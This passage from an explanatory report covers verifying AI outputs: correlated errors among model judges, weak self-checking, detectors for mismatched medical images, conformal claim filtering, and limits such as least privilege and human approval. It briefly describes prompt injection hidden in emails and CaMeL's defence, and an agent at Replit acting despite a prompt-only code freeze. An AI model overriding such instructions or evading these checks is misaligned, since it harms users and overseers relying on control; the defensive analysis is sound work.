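Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured correlations of this size. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

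n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected by chance. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

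People disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items. On such items, an "error" may be a minority reading that the models share, so the figures may be worse than for questions with clear answers. But Kohli found a similar result, the equivalent of 2.0 independent judges, when the models had to choose the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder result for ten other models on the same kind of task, with an average correlation of 0.206 and the equivalent of 3.5 independent judges.

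*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but on different questions. Part of the 0.77 may come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.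 A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Mistakes in the answer key would inflate these figures, because models that agreed on the right answer would appear to share an error. Questions with one especially plausible wrong option would also inflate them.

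Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting wrong answers by using the other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match. Across 38 models and ten tests, shared errors were still more common than this estimate. They also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. Texts with patterns in common compress better together, so the researchers compressed the models' answers to open-ended questions in pairs, adjusting for how often each character occurred. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the answers by meaning instead gave 0.141 and 0.139, so it did not predict shared errors in this way. The advantage of compression is modest,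 and these results do not show whether it would hold for a particular use.

A developer can use the second model as a judge or as another solver. A judge reads the finished answer, so a convincing error can sway its verdict, whereas a second solver works on the question without seeing the first answer. If the solvers must agree, an error escapes only when they are all wrong in the same way. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for how often this happens. If four models each err 4% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the formula predicts that all four will be wrong on about 1,500 questions in a million. If each wrong model has an even chance of giving the same popular wrong answer, all four will give it on about 94 of those questions.

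Liu tested four models from different developers. They never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, but they did on 0.4% of problems in a larger mathematics set, 3.0% of graduate science questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Liu attributes the last figure to the test's ten answer options, which make models more likely to choose the same wrong answer. But four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all agree only once in 729 times, so shared misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key seem more likely explanations. The panel's accuracy was also only 46% on MMLU-Pro and 37% on the science questions, well below what developers usually report for such models, so the test conditions may have contributed to the shared errors.

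The same experiment showed that models evaluate their own work poorly. One model wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Selecting by the model's own scores gave a correct solution for 30.0% of the problems, a majority vote for 36.7%, and comparison with the panel's answer for 56.7%, the highest rate possible with those solutions. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar weakness on questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even though the test did not reveal who had written them.

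A developer can measure how often a particular judge is wrong by testing it on problems with known answers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) does this with mathematics, giving the judge a problem and a worked solution but not the correct answer. The judge accepted some wrong solutions that looked convincing and rejected some right ones that looked unusual. These error rates apply to mathematics, and a judge could do better or worse on essays or medical advice.

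### Checking the input instead of the answer

If an image is missing, a judge that reads only the answer has no evidence that anything is wrong. Asking the same model repeatedly does not help much either. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that samples 11 answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The method scored 0.61 at separating matching images from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

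They therefore built a detector that compares the image with the question. It uses CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to an image and its caption. CLIP divides the image into patches and processes them in 32 layers. At each layer, the detector measures how similar the ten best-matching patches are to the question. The similarity tends to rise in the later layers if the image is relevant and to stay flat otherwise. The detector combines this pattern with the overall similarity between image and question. A separate test of pixel brightness catches blank images.

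The test set had 19,004 pairs of images and questions. A quarter of the pairs had the right image, a quarter had a wrong image of the same kind, a quarter had an image of a different kind, and a quarter had a black image. Without the detector, 14 models produced mirages (answers to invalid pairs) for 57.3% to 75.0% of all the pairs. With it, the rate was 7.5%. Only three quarters of the pairs were invalid, so the models answered 76% to 100% of the invalid pairs without the detector, and the detector let 10% through.

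The detector also sorted only 83.5% of the pairs correctly, and the remaining error implies that it rejected about a third of the valid images. A larger version adds the model's own assessment of whether the image fits, and a classifier trained on labelled examples. Depending on the model, it let through 8% to 10% of invalid pairs and rejected 19% to 37% of valid ones. It added 174 milliseconds to an answer that took about 2.7 seconds, so its main drawback is that it rejects valid images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it rejected 25% of them. If 1% of incoming images were invalid, in the same mix as in the test, it would reject about 27 valid images for each invalid one it stopped.

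The errors were concentrated in the cases that matter most in a hospital. The larger version of the same model caught every black image and 96% of wrong images of a different kind, but only 80% of those of the same kind. In one collection of chest X-rays, it accepted another patient's X-ray 266 times out of 400. Comparing the image with an outside record would be more reliable in these cases, for example by checking the patient number stored with the image against the number in the request.

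In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to detect mirages from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. When a question comes with an image, nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it is a mirage, so they labelled training examples by running each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they counted the answer with the image as a mirage. If the model instead said, when the image was removed, that it could not see one, they counted the answer with the image as genuine.

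The best probes reached 97% to 98% accuracy on questions about radiology images, but they compared matched examples, one a mirage and one not, while a hospital has only the single answer it wants to check. Simple probes that read one answer at a time, using the main activations passed between layers, were right 57% to 75% of the time on the balanced pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The labels are also uncertain, because a model can use an X-ray and still reach the answer it would have guessed. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which outside customers don't have for most commercial models.

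### Selective answering and conformal guarantees

Selective answering means releasing only the answers with the highest detector scores. For four of the models, Miah and colleagues found that 24–28% of the answers released by their larger detector were mirages. When they withheld the least certain fifth of decisions, that share fell to 13–17%, but the share of valid questions that got an answer also fell, from 64–81% to 50–63%.

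An operator who picks a cut-off by eye does not know what error rate to expect on new questions. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe how to apply it to text:

1. Collect a set of questions, the calibration set, and have the model answer them.
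2. Split each answer into separate claims, give each claim a score for how likely it is to be true, and check which claims really are true.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. Sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of answers and α is the acceptable error rate.
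5. In every new answer, delete the claims that do not score above this cut-off.

For example, suppose that an answer contains four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and that only the third is false. Its cut-off is 0.60, which also removes the true claim at 0.40. With 99 such answers and an α of 10%, the operator takes the 90th lowest cut-off. If a new question is of the same kind as the others, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the full set. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the chosen one, in which case every claim that remains is true:

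P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any model and any way of scoring claims. The scores affect only how much text the program keeps. But with only 50 calibration answers, no cut-off can guarantee 99%. The formula would set the cut-off at the 51st of 50 values, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to delete everything.

A poor scoring method can delete much of the correct text along with the errors. Suppose every answer contains one false claim and the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. A 90% guarantee then needs a cut-off of 0.9, which also deletes 90% of the true claims. If only one answer in five contains a false claim, a cut-off of 0.5 is enough, and half of the true claims survive. A perfect scoring method would delete no true claims. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) similarly notes that the quality of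 the result depends on how well the method scores claims and how many false ones the model produces.

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who introduced this kind of filtering in 2024, reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. But when Chen and colleagues tested stricter guarantee levels on biographies, few true claims survived, whichever scoring method they used. Some answers were left empty, and an empty answer counts as fully true. Larger language models were not consistently better at scoring claims. A small model trained to decide whether a document supports a claim did at least as well, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

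Repairing a filtered text can undo the filter's guarantee. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that deleting claims often leaves an answer incomplete or unhelpful, and that a language model asked to smooth the remaining text may add new false claims.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that the order of the cases carries no information. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on another model's answers, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including similar false claims in the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

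Even a change of settings can break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four sets of questions and found that, with the same questions, reliability suffered when the temperature changed or when the model's numbers were stored less precisely to save memory. An operator would therefore have to recalibrate after such changes by checking a new set of answers for truth.

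The guarantee is also an average over all questions, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that it may not hold for every topic. If 90% of questions are about common illnesses and the filter succeeds on 95% of them, it can succeed on only 45% of questions about rare illnesses and still reach 90% overall. Some versions also guarantee less than they appear to. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, limits the expected share of unsupported claims among those it keeps. With a 10% limit, every ten-claim description could contain one unsupported claim, whereas the filter described above would leave at least 90% of answers with no unsupported claims.

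### Limiting the damage when a check fails

Since some errors pass every check, engineers also limit what a wrong output can do. The oldest method is to give a program only the permissions its task needs, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the principle of least privilege in 1975. An agent that writes sales reports needs to read the sales table but not change it. If it connects through a read-only account, the database rejects any command to delete the table, regardless of the agent's prompt or output. The agent can still report the wrong figures, and if it can also send messages, it can leak any data it can read.

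Narrow permissions make some legitimate tasks impossible. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues measured this effect in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which presents a system called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the system reads any outside text. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts information from emails and web pages. The system records where each piece of information came from and uses rules to restrict where it may go. An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan, though CaMeL does not prevent mistakes in the plan itself. CaMeL completed 77% of a set of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

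Reversible actions leave time to notice an error. A database can treat a change as provisional until a program confirms it. If an agent's command was meant to delete one order but would delete 1,200, the program can count the affected rows and cancel the change. A system can also move deleted files to a folder and erase them after 30 days, though this takes more storage. Backups work only if the agent cannot delete them too, and restoring one loses whatever changed after it was made, which can be up to an hour of customers' orders if backups are hourly.

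A delay can help before actions that nobody can reliably undo, such as sending an email or leaking a password. For example, an installer can refuse packages that are less than a week old. That rule would probably have blocked the harmful package in Anthropic's tests, which did its damage within about an hour. It would also hold back an urgent security fix for a week unless somebody made an exception.

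For actions that nobody can undo, a developer can require approval from a person or a separate program. The approver should see the exact command, account number or recipient, because the agent's summary may be wrong in the same way as the action. The system that carries out the action must also enforce the approval step, whereas the "code freeze" at Replit was only an instruction in the prompt. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person spends 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than an hour a day.

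Narrow permissions can reduce this work, because harmless actions need no approval. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that confining its coding agent to certain folders and network addresses cut approval requests by 84% in internal use. In the example, that would leave 32 requests a day, or about 11 minutes of work. The figure does not measure how many harmful actions the remaining approvals would stop.

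Labels on filled-in content make errors easier to find and correct, though they don't prevent them. In the hotel booking, the program could store the number of guests as "2, assumed" and show that on the confirmation page, which would give the father of two a reason to check it. A restored photograph can carry a note saying which parts a model generated and a link to the original. The label has to stay with the content when it passes to another system. If the hotel's own system has a field for the number 2 but none for "assumed", the receptionist sees an ordinary booking for two.
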